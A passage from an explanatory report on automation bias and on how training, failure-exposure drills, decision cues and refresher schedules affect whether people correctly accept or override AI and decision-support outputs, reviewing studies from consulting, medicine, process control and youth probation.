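The workshop group rejected more poor prompts without rejecting many more good ones. A course should aim for this pattern, but the evidence that pupils became better at telling the two apart is weak. The workshop group's average d' for prompts was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The workshop's effects on good and poor prompts also did not differ significantly.

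Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on doubts. Afterwards, pupils who noticed an incomplete prompt were perhaps more willing to rewrite it or ask another question, which would explain why follow-up questions doubled while discrimination changed little. The workshop may also have taught pupils to write better replacements, because the untaught pupils' answers tended to be worse when they replaced a good prompt, and the workshop group's answers showed no comparable drop.

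The suggested prompts came from a worksheet rather than the chatbot, so rejecting one is not the same as overriding decision support. A more direct measure was whether pupils thought the chatbot's answers were correct. The workshop group's judgements followed prompt quality more closely than the other group's. However, the researchers analysed these judgements only when pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. The workshop group had rejected more poor prompts, so the remaining cases may not have been comparable.

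The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomising pupils, and they had no measure of prior science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also included practice in judging flawed answers, so its results do not isolate the effect of the explanations.

### Teaching people to prompt

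Training can teach people to use an AI system more effectively without teaching them when to reject its output. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this kind of training in a field experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first published in 2023. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering (how to write effective prompts).

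Some consultants worked on product development tasks that suited GPT-4. With AI, they completed 12.2% more tasks, 25.1% faster and at higher quality. Others worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for the model. To solve it, consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with interview comments.

On this harder case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who also received the overview. These rates come from Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment. MIT Sloan reports the falls as 13 and 24 percentage points and quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

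Among the consultants with GPT-4, those who received the overview did 10.6 points worse than those who did not. If the 758 consultants were split evenly across the two kinds of task and three conditions, each group had about 126 people, and a difference of that size could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The result gives no reason to think that prompt training protects people from wrong advice, and suggests that it may make them more vulnerable.

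The reason is less clear. The overview may have made consultants more confident in GPT-4, or helped them produce more persuasive wrong answers. Without a count of how often each group rejected correct advice, the experiment also cannot show whether the overview made consultants worse at telling good advice from bad.

### Test scores and decisions

Organisations often judge a course using only a questionnaire or a quiz. In the Estonian experiment, students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they did not make better decisions about its solutions. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own understanding and habits predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor their final scores.

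Knowledge tests can be misleading too. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) studied a US Navy course that taught robot operators about AI capabilities, data quality, and how to recognise and correct failures. Two cohorts of 13 trainees took part. The researchers report that trainees did better on practical tasks after the course, but not on general AI literacy tests. Scores on those tests also did not broadly predict how well trainees did in a later competition.

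The general test included a question on which of four research fields is part of AI. A set of questions about naval scenarios was more useful and correlated highly with some of the other competition tasks. In one question, a model was used to predict landing-gear failures, and engineers' reports often contained only the words "mechanical issue". Trainees had to recognise that such vague reports could prevent the model from learning useful patterns.

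The Navy study is weak evidence about the effect of the course because the comparison group in the second competition had only five early-career intelligence specialists. The study also did not measure overriding. The researchers left out the curriculum's module on decision support and uncertainty because they considered it less relevant to robot operators. Their findings better support testing people on cases like those they will meet at work, including outputs they should accept.

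### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The trial that people most often need to interpret carefully is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

 

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a study that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources.

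The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received recommendations without errors, and the other received recommendations with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six. Physicians who did not know which group they were scoring graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
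|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

According to the trial's listing on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a clinically reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none, so the second row is not simply the share of correct diagnoses.

The raw difference is one group's average score minus the other's. The adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in the characteristics the model includes. With only 22 physicians in each group, randomisation can easily leave one group with more experienced members, for example. Here the adjustment widened the gap, which implies that the group given flawed advice had, on balance, characteristics associated with higher scores.

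The 2025 preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the adjusted difference. That is about as narrow as it would be if all 264 case scores were independent, but each physician contributed up to six of them, so they were not independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

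Both averages include the three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the raw loss on those cases was about 23 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course did not remove the harm from wrong advice, but not whether it changed the amount of harm. If untrained physicians had lost 20 points from the same errors, the course would have prevented about 8 points of harm. If they had lost 12, it would have prevented almost none, and if they had lost 5, it would have made the harm worse.

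In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)*, second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI before working through cases with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence. Since the lecture was part of the exercise, the pilot cannot show how they would have done without the lecture.

### Is the harm specific to AI?

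In a reply to the physicians' trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source can lead a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis. The source could be a mistaken referral letter or a confident colleague. The trial did not test the same errors presented as human advice, so it cannot show that physicians gave them extra weight because they came from AI. Hospitals have to deal with the harm either way, but if the objection is right, teaching doctors about AI addresses only part of the cause.

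The comparison group received error-free advice, so even a physician who recognised every planted error would have lacked the correct recommendations that group had. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect missing help rather than misplaced trust.

An earlier trial gives a rough idea of how much that help could improve diagnostic reasoning. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians in Pakistan, all trained to use language models, to work with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. Among the 58 who completed the trial, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points.

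If access to useful advice adds 27.5 points per case, losing it in three of six cases would lower the average by about 14 points, almost exactly the adjusted loss in the trial with planted errors. The match may be a coincidence, because the trials may have differed in their cases and participants, and scores were much higher in the later one. But without a third group that received no AI advice, nobody can say how much of the loss came from physicians being misled and how much from their missing useful advice.

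The access trial also shows the opposite problem, as the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it. Some physicians probably ignored or overrode good advice. Part of the gap may instead reflect how fully the model wrote out its reasoning, since the graders also gave credit for evidence and next steps. A course that only encouraged these physicians to be sceptical could have made their results worse.

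The trial does not show that training made access worthwhile, because everyone in it was trained. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from access among 50 physicians, with scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. Training could explain the contrast between the two trials, but so could differences in cases, models and experience. The physicians in the 2024 trial also had much less to gain, since the score without the model in Pakistan was only 42.6%.

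### Cues at the moment of decision

Physicians who have been taught that AI models sometimes make mistakes still have to judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues could help with this. Their 72 participants had been trained in AI, for at least 10 hours according to the recruitment notice on DecenTrialz. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

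Half of the design resembled the earlier trial, but this time both groups received the same mix of right and wrong advice. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then saw each recommendation with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families.

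Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the loss in the earlier trial. Everyone had prior training, so the result estimates what the cues add to a course. Whether they would help untrained physicians as much is unknown.

The case-specific rating is the more likely source of the benefit, because it can differ between right and wrong recommendations, while an overall accuracy figure is the same for both. The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot confirm which of them worked. As an invented example, suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a red light appears on 80 of its 100 wrong outputs and 90 of its right ones. Then 47% of the 170 outputs with a red light are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the other 830. A user who checks only the outputs with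 a red light can find 80% of the errors by examining 17% of the cases.

The ratings also come from AI systems. In the example, 20 wrong outputs have no red light, and users who trust the light may check them less carefully than before. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other language models to detect. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one, especially if they were trained on similar texts. A hospital would need to test such ratings on errors its system really makes, and count how often the ratings lead clinicians to reject sound advice.

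### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Few of these studies can separate an improvement in sensitivity from a greater readiness to reject all outputs.

| Study | Effect of teaching | What limits the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | More suspicion, with no sign of better discrimination | 36 students |
| Clerc and colleagues | More rejection of poor prompts, possibly with better discrimination | No randomisation of pupils, and prompts instead of planted errors |
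| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Possibly more reliance on wrong advice after prompt training | No count of right advice rejected |
| Bogart and colleagues | Cannot tell | No measure of overriding |
| Qazi and colleagues, planted errors | Cannot tell | No untaught group |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | Cannot tell | No untaught group |
| Qazi and colleagues, cues | Cannot tell | Cues varied, but teaching did not |

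Morrill and Noetel's short text is the clearest reported case of teaching that helped users tell right advice from wrong. It made them less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice, whereas the Estonian experiment found that teaching made users more likely to reject right advice. The French workshop, which involved active practice, had more encouraging results, so the length of a course may matter less than what people do in it.

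A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning physicians to take the course before or after a test in which they all receive the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. Comparing how often each group rejected right and wrong recommendations would show whether the course helped physicians tell them apart. Adding cues for a random half of each group would show whether the cues work without the course. All the physicians would still receive the training.

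## Practising on the model's own mistakes

In failure exposure, nurses practise on cases where the model is prone to error. For example, they read the chart of a patient on the first day after surgery, when sepsis alerts are often false, and decide whether to act on the alert. They then learn whether it was right, which they often can't find out in ordinary work. A lecture could also warn them about these false alerts, but with practice they see what one looks like and rehearse the check that exposes the error.

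To show that practising on a model's mistakes adds something, an experiment has to compare people who have encountered errors in training with people who have only been told about them. The earliest such comparisons come from research on industrial process control.

### Missing alarms and wrong diagnoses

In the 2000s, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several experiments with a simulated spacecraft. Participants supervised a life-support system that normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits automatically. When a valve blocked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but had to click on each one to see it. The aid could fail by raising no alarm, which can lead to an error of omission, or by naming the wrong fault, which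 can lead to an error of commission.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 23 engineering students on this aid. All of them were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them after each round how well they had detected faults. For the other half, it worked perfectly. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

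| | Met missed faults in training | Only heard about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

(The last row gives the rate for both groups together, which hardly differed.)

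Trainees who had seen the aid miss faults during training checked the system more often when it seemed to be working normally, and most of them caught the first fault that the aid missed afterwards. The other group caught up after experiencing one miss, so one failure on the job seems to have been as effective as the training. In a hospital, that first miss could harm a patient.

The training did not protect people from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern from a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, whose trainees had met wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard about errors, but did not look at the system more often while no alarm was showing. In a later experiment, each person practised with an aid that was reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and was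 tested a week later. People who had practised with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis.

Nurses who practise only on false sepsis alerts may therefore get no better at noticing a septic patient for whom no alert appears, so they need to practise on both kinds of error.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether people who have seen an aid make one wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow the next wrong one. All 88 students knew that the aid was imperfect. Its first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half of them, and all of them received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after five or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed this final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the earlier failure probably helped,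 but the evidence rests on only 11 students' mistakes.

Five of those 11 students had opened all the information that contradicted the aid. When the researchers questioned them, four of the five seemed to have looked at it without taking it in. All five would have passed a drill that only checks whether trainees opened the right screens, so trainees should also have to say what the evidence shows.

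The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevented" means eliminated, since practice on the right kind of failure appears to reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Reichenbach and colleagues report that 20% to 75% of participants in the group's previous experiments, including one by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008), followed the aid when it unexpectedly gave a wrong diagnosis.

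These experiments also do not show whether the trainees became better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, because neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues measured how often people rejected correct diagnoses. The simulation also favoured checking, since people could always use the data on the screen to determine whether a diagnosis was right.

### Finding the cases worth teaching

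The researchers in the spacecraft experiments decided where the aid would fail, but a deployer has to find out where its own model fails and whether its staff would do better there. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches past cases for this information and turns it into lessons.

The method starts with cases whose right answer is known. People decide cases alone and with the model's help, which gives a record of their own answers and of when they used the model's. The record of when they used the model's answers is needed because users already have habits in how they use the model, and a lesson is useful only where a habit makes them less accurate.

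A program then arranges the cases so that similar ones lie close together, and searches for groups of neighbours, called regions, in which a simple rule would beat the habit. The rule is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". For a region N and a rule r, the gain is

G(N, r) = sum over all cases in N of [loss(habit) − loss(r)].

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the gain is the number of errors that the rule would remove. The program keeps a region if the gain is large enough, the region is neither too small nor too large, and the same action is best in most of its cases. It then searches for the next region, taking into account the rules already found.

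In an invented example, users look for traffic lights in a region of 50 street images. Working alone, people get 40 right, while the model gets 30 right. With the model's help, they use its answer for 30 images, 14 of them wrongly, and their own for the other 20, five of them wrongly, which makes 19 errors. Compared with this habit, always using the model would lead to 20 errors, a gain of −1, and ignoring it would lead to 10, a gain of 9, so the lesson for this region is to ignore the model.

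In another region, the model might be right 60% of the time and people alone only 45%. A list of the model's weak spots would include this region and make users distrust the model there, even though they would do better to follow it. The method therefore needs data on human errors as well as the model's.

Next, a language model describes each region in words. It receives 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a first description. The program then finds the outside case that fits this description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model revise the description. In one illustration, the first description covered highways at night in any weather. It left out that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. After two rounds, the description specified clear and uncongested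 highways.

In the lessons, trainees see a case from a region together with the model's output and give their answer. They learn whether they and the model were right, then read the description of the region, the recommended action, and how well people and the model do there. They can also browse other cases from the region. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The descriptions tell trainees the pattern because, in an earlier study by the same researchers, trainees had to work it out themselves and only half described it accurately. Those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

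Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people recruited online, about 50 in each condition. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred images with help from an image-recognition model, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. During the test, some participants also saw on-screen advice about whether to use the model's answer.

| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
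|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With on-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With simpler lessons (examples and right/wrong feedback) | 80.4% | Not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points. Without lessons, participants made about 1.8 more detrimental overrides than corrective ones per 100 images. With lessons, they made about 3.6 more corrective overrides than detrimental ones. They also used the model's answer more often after the lessons, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%, so the training did not work by making them suspicious of the model. All participants, including the comparison group, had read a summary of the model's accuracy overall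 and on several kinds of image, so the gain shows what practice added to good documentation.

It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. The simpler lessons used regions from a different search method and left out the descriptions. Their 3.2-point gain was not statistically significant, but the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could also easily be due to chance. Simpler practice may therefore still be useful to a deployer that cannot run the full search.

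The lessons did not help people with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had less to learn because GPT-3.5 was so much better than they were, and because its explanations often showed when its answers were uncertain. On-screen advice without lessons lowered accuracy by about 5 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p ≈ 0.10), and added 6 seconds per question. In the traffic-light task, people who had taken the lessons did no better with the advice than without it.

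### When seeing errors puts users off

Seeing a model make mistakes can also teach people to avoid it when they ought to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this reaction in 2015 and called it algorithm aversion. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and they judge the tools more harshly than human advisers who make mistakes.

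An early mistake by the aid can also have a lasting effect on trust. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start trusted the aid much less afterwards. Their trust recovered slowly over the correct diagnoses that followed but never reached the level of the group without an early failure. They also checked more of the relevant data (97.4% compared with 92.0%) without taking significantly longer to decide. Their lower trust did not obviously harm their work, but where checking takes ten minutes instead of a few clicks, the same loss of trust could lead people to ignore the system.

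Anthis and colleagues measured how errors affect the use of a generative AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 American adults first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A higher bid meant they expected more from the tool.

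Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because a tool that fails at easy tasks and succeeds at hard ones is difficult to predict. An exploratory analysis found an effect of diagram complexity among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors.

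A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Compared with these amounts, participants undervalued the best version of the tool most, although they may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions. The experiment did not measure whether they would have rejected correct diagrams. For training, it suggests that the number of errors in a demonstration affects how willing people are to use a tool, and that easy and hard errors may matter about equally.

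Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried the opposite kind of practice. Participants tracked the movements of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. Training required them to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they could later choose, they did less of both, but still did better than on trials without the aid. Staff who ignore a good model may benefit more from practice in using it well than from practice on more of its mistakes.

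### How many errors to plant

Users learn slowly about a model's errors from drills that keep its real error rate. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, a drill of 20 random cases contains two errors on average, and about one such drill in eight contains none. Adding more errors solves this but can teach users to reject outputs too readily.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large this effect could be. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold that produces the most correct decisions is

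c = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d',

where p is the model's accuracy and d' is how well the user tells right outputs from wrong ones. Take the untrained user from the earlier example, with a d' of 1.53. In a drill where half the outputs are wrong, the best threshold is 0. At work, where a tenth are wrong, it is 1.44.

| Correct decisions | In the drill (half wrong) | At work (a tenth wrong) |
|---|---|---|
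| With the threshold that suits the drill | 78% | 78% |
| With the threshold that suits the work | 62% | 91% |

In this drill half the model's outputs are wrong, but at work it is right in 90% of cases. A trainee who learned to score well in the drill and kept the same threshold for overriding the model at work would do far worse than the model alone. A trainee with the right threshold for work would score poorly in the drill. The drill would teach a suitable threshold only if following a wrong output were nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

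The share of planted errors therefore doesn't need to match the real error rate while trainees are learning what errors look like, but trainees should know the real rate and that the drill contains extra errors. They should also finish with a realistic mix of cases. This advice follows from the arithmetic and from the bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment. None of the experiments described here compared drills with different shares of errors.

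### A drill for a sepsis alert

A deployer could build such a drill for the alert in ward A, the invented ward from the section on limitations. Among 1,000 patients, the tool raises 135 alerts, of which 95 are false. It raises none for the other 865 patients, ten of whom have sepsis. The drill has to cover both false alerts and missed cases. False alerts are common enough to include at their real rate, but missed cases make up only 1.2% of patients without an alert, so the drill has to include them at a higher rate.

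| Part | Cases | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20 alerts, 14 false and 6 right, as on the ward | After each case |
| No alert | 20 patients, 4 of them with sepsis, with a note that the real share is 1.2% | After each case |
| Test | 40 new cases in the same proportions | At the end |

Practice cases should come from the ward's own records, with alerts from the current version of the tool. Two senior clinicians review each full record without seeing the alert, and the drill uses only cases on which they agree. Trainees see only what staff knew at the time. Some false alerts should look convincing and some correct ones should look doubtful, because otherwise trainees will learn to spot only obvious errors.

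Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, similarly propose that clinicians work through past periods in which fewer and fewer of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were right, look for signs of alert fatigue, and practise giving structured reasons for an override. They also suggest that staff review a library of wrong predictions together. They did not test either idea in their review.

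**Independent judgement.** Trainees first read the chart without the tool's output and write down whether they would start a sepsis work-up. They then see whether the tool gave an alert, make a final decision and name the finding that decided it. In the test, the output appears from the start, as it does on the ward.

Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, also recommend an independent first assessment. They add a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition, and simulations that contain deliberately wrong AI advice. They did not test these proposals in a trial either.

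In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked the likely diagnoses in a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the 94 students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a high rating did not mean that the chatbot had helped. Every student made a first ranking, so the exercise cannot show whether doing so protects against bad advice.

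After each practice case, trainees learn whether the patient had sepsis and whether they and the tool were right. As in Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, they also read what kind of case it was and how well the tool and the staff usually do on such cases. For example, if the patient had surgery the day before, the feedback could name the blood result that distinguished a normal recovery from an infection. Trainees repeat the cases they got wrong before the test.

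The score has to cover both kinds of override, for patients with an alert and for patients without one. When the tool raised no alert, overriding it means starting a work-up anyway. The right-hand column applies a hypothetical trainee's test results to the 1,000 patients on the ward.

| | In the test | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts dismissed (corrective) | 9 of 14 | 61 of 95 |
| Right alerts dismissed (detrimental) | 1 of 6 | 7 of 40 |
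| Missed cases found (corrective) | 2 of 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Needless work-ups without an alert (detrimental) | 3 of 16 | 160 of 855 |

In the test, the trainee makes 11 corrective overrides and four detrimental ones. On the ward, the same behaviour would produce about 66 corrective and 167 detrimental overrides, because patients without an alert and without sepsis are much more common there. The trainee may have learned from the extra missed cases to suspect sepsis too often. Finding five more patients with sepsis could justify 160 blood tests, but probably not 160 courses of antibiotics.

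The test has only four missed cases and six correct alerts, so these rates are too uncertain to grade an individual nurse. Pooled over 20 nurses, they would show fairly well whether the drill leaves staff too trusting or too suspicious of the model, and on which outputs.

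## How often training needs repeating

A test at the end of a drill measures staff while the lessons are fresh. A hospital also needs to know how the same nurses will handle alerts six months later, and whether more frequent training would change how often they override the tool. It also needs to know whether that training would lead them to reject more of the tool's wrong outputs without also rejecting more of its correct ones.

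No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users of decision support to different training intervals and counted how often each group rejected right and wrong outputs. There seems to be no such trial for the risk-assessment instruments used in probation either, although some agencies have given their officers refresher ("booster") training for years. Anyone who chooses a yearly or quarterly schedule is relying on general reasoning and on evidence from other kinds of training.

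### Why one course may not last

People forget training they do not use. Vincent, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Studying Drivers of Risk and Needs Assessment Instrument Implementation in Juvenile Justice*, report an extreme case from the United States, where one agency trained its staff several years before introducing its risk assessment tool and then had to train them again. People may also forget some lessons faster than others. A nurse may remember that many alerts are false but forget which blood result identifies a false one, and would then distrust the alerts without being able to tell which were wrong.

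Users can also get used to a system that is nearly always right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop they caused.

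Long runs of false alerts have the opposite effect. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts and names workload and repeated exposure as causes of alert fatigue. A refresher for users who see many false alerts would have to remind them what a correct alert looks like, whereas users of a very reliable system need a reminder of its errors.

A model update can make old lessons wrong. Take the earlier example of a model that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 60 of them in one group of patients that users have learned to check closely. If users catch all 60 and reject no correct outputs, they get 960 cases right. The provider then releases a version that makes 70 errors, ten in that group and 60 elsewhere. The model alone now gets 930 cases right instead of 900, but users who keep checking the same group catch only ten errors, so their total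 falls from 960 to 940.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update that makes a model more accurate can leave the person and the model together less accurate. They propose measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the invented example, errors outside the group rise from 40 to 60. Compatibility is therefore at most 98%, which still means the new version gets at least 20 cases wrong that the old version got right. A deployer can find such cases by running both versions on the same past records.

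Staff turnover also makes it necessary to repeat training. Vincent, Drawbridge and Perrault (2021), in *Long-Term Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Risk-Needs Assessment*, studied five youth-probation offices in Pennsylvania and Louisiana seven years after the offices had introduced a risk tool. Only 40 of the 87 officers had been in their office since the tool was introduced, and in one office only four of 17 had. Losing a tenth of the staff each year would produce roughly the same result. If the offices had trained people only at the launch, more than half of the current officers would have missed the training.

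### What repetition does to the arithmetic

A simple model shows what is at stake in the choice of interval. All its numbers are invented. A course lifts h, the share of wrong outputs that users reject, from 0.30 to 0.50, and the gain then fades with a time constant of six months. After t months,

h(t) = 0.30 + 0.20e^(−t/6).

About 37% of the gain is left after six months and 14% after a year. If refreshers take place every T months and each one restores h to 0.50, the average over time is

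average h = 0.30 + 0.20k, where k = (6/T)(1 − e^(−T/6)).

The factor k is the share of the full gain that users keep on average. The table applies k to 1,000 cases, with a model that is right in 90% of them. In one column, the share of correct outputs that users reject, f, stays at 0.02. In the other, the course also raises f to 0.10, as the course in suspicion did in the first section, and this increase fades at the same rate as the gain.

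| Refresher | k | Average h | Correct decisions if f stays at 0.02 | Correct decisions if f also rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.30 | 912 | 912 |
| Yearly | 0.43 | 0.39 | 921 | 890 |
| Half-yearly | 0.63 | 0.43 | 925 | 879 |
| Quarterly | 0.79 | 0.46 | 928 | 871 |
| Monthly | 0.92 | 0.48 | 930 | 864 |

If f stays the same, moving from yearly to quarterly training adds about seven correct decisions per 1,000. Moving from quarterly to monthly adds fewer than three, for eight more sessions a year. If f rises as well, quarterly training costs about 18 correct decisions compared with yearly training. Frequency multiplies whatever the course does, because the change in final accuracy is

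k[(1 − p)Δh − pΔf],

and k is always positive. Repeating a course that makes users worse only keeps them worse for more of the year.

This changes if the two effects fade at different speeds. Immediately after a course that raises h by 0.20, as before, but f by only 0.02, users make two more correct decisions per 1,000 than they did without training. If the extra suspicion fades half as fast as the skill, users who train yearly make on average about three fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than if they had never taken the course. A test on the last day of the course would not reveal this, so a deployer also needs to test staff some months later.

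The right interval depends heavily on the time constant of forgetting, which nobody seems to have measured for overriding. If it were two years, yearly training would preserve 79% of the gain on average, and quarterly training 94%. If it were one month, yearly training would preserve 8% and quarterly training 32%, so staff would need something closer to continuous practice. These figures assume that forgetting follows an exponential curve, which it may not.

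The sample size needed also helps explain why no trial exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an average h of 0.39 and one of 0.46, researchers would need about 760 wrong outputs in each group. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that means about 7,600 decisions per group, all with a known right answer. In practice they would need even more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

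### Booster training in youth probation

The probation study is the closest available evidence, because the offices used decision support for years and adopted different refresher schedules. Officers assess each young person, which produces a risk level and a list of needs, and then make recommendations to the court. Researchers trained the officers at the start and again about six months later. By the seventh year, the Pennsylvania offices held refreshers twice a year, one Louisiana office held them yearly, and the other Louisiana office had held only one since 2010.

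Vincent, Drawbridge and Perrault asked officers to rate, from 0 (never) to 7 (always), how often they recommended case outcomes that were stricter or more lenient than the risk level indicated. The officers also took a test on the principles for matching supervision and services to risk and needs.

| Office | Boosters | Officers rating their recommendations | Stricter | More lenient | Knowledge test |
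|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania 1 | Twice a year | 17 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Pennsylvania 2 | Twice a year | 19 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 68% |
| Pennsylvania 3 | Twice a year | 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 60% |
| Louisiana 1 | Yearly | 15 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 64% |
| Louisiana 2 | One since 2010 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 56% |

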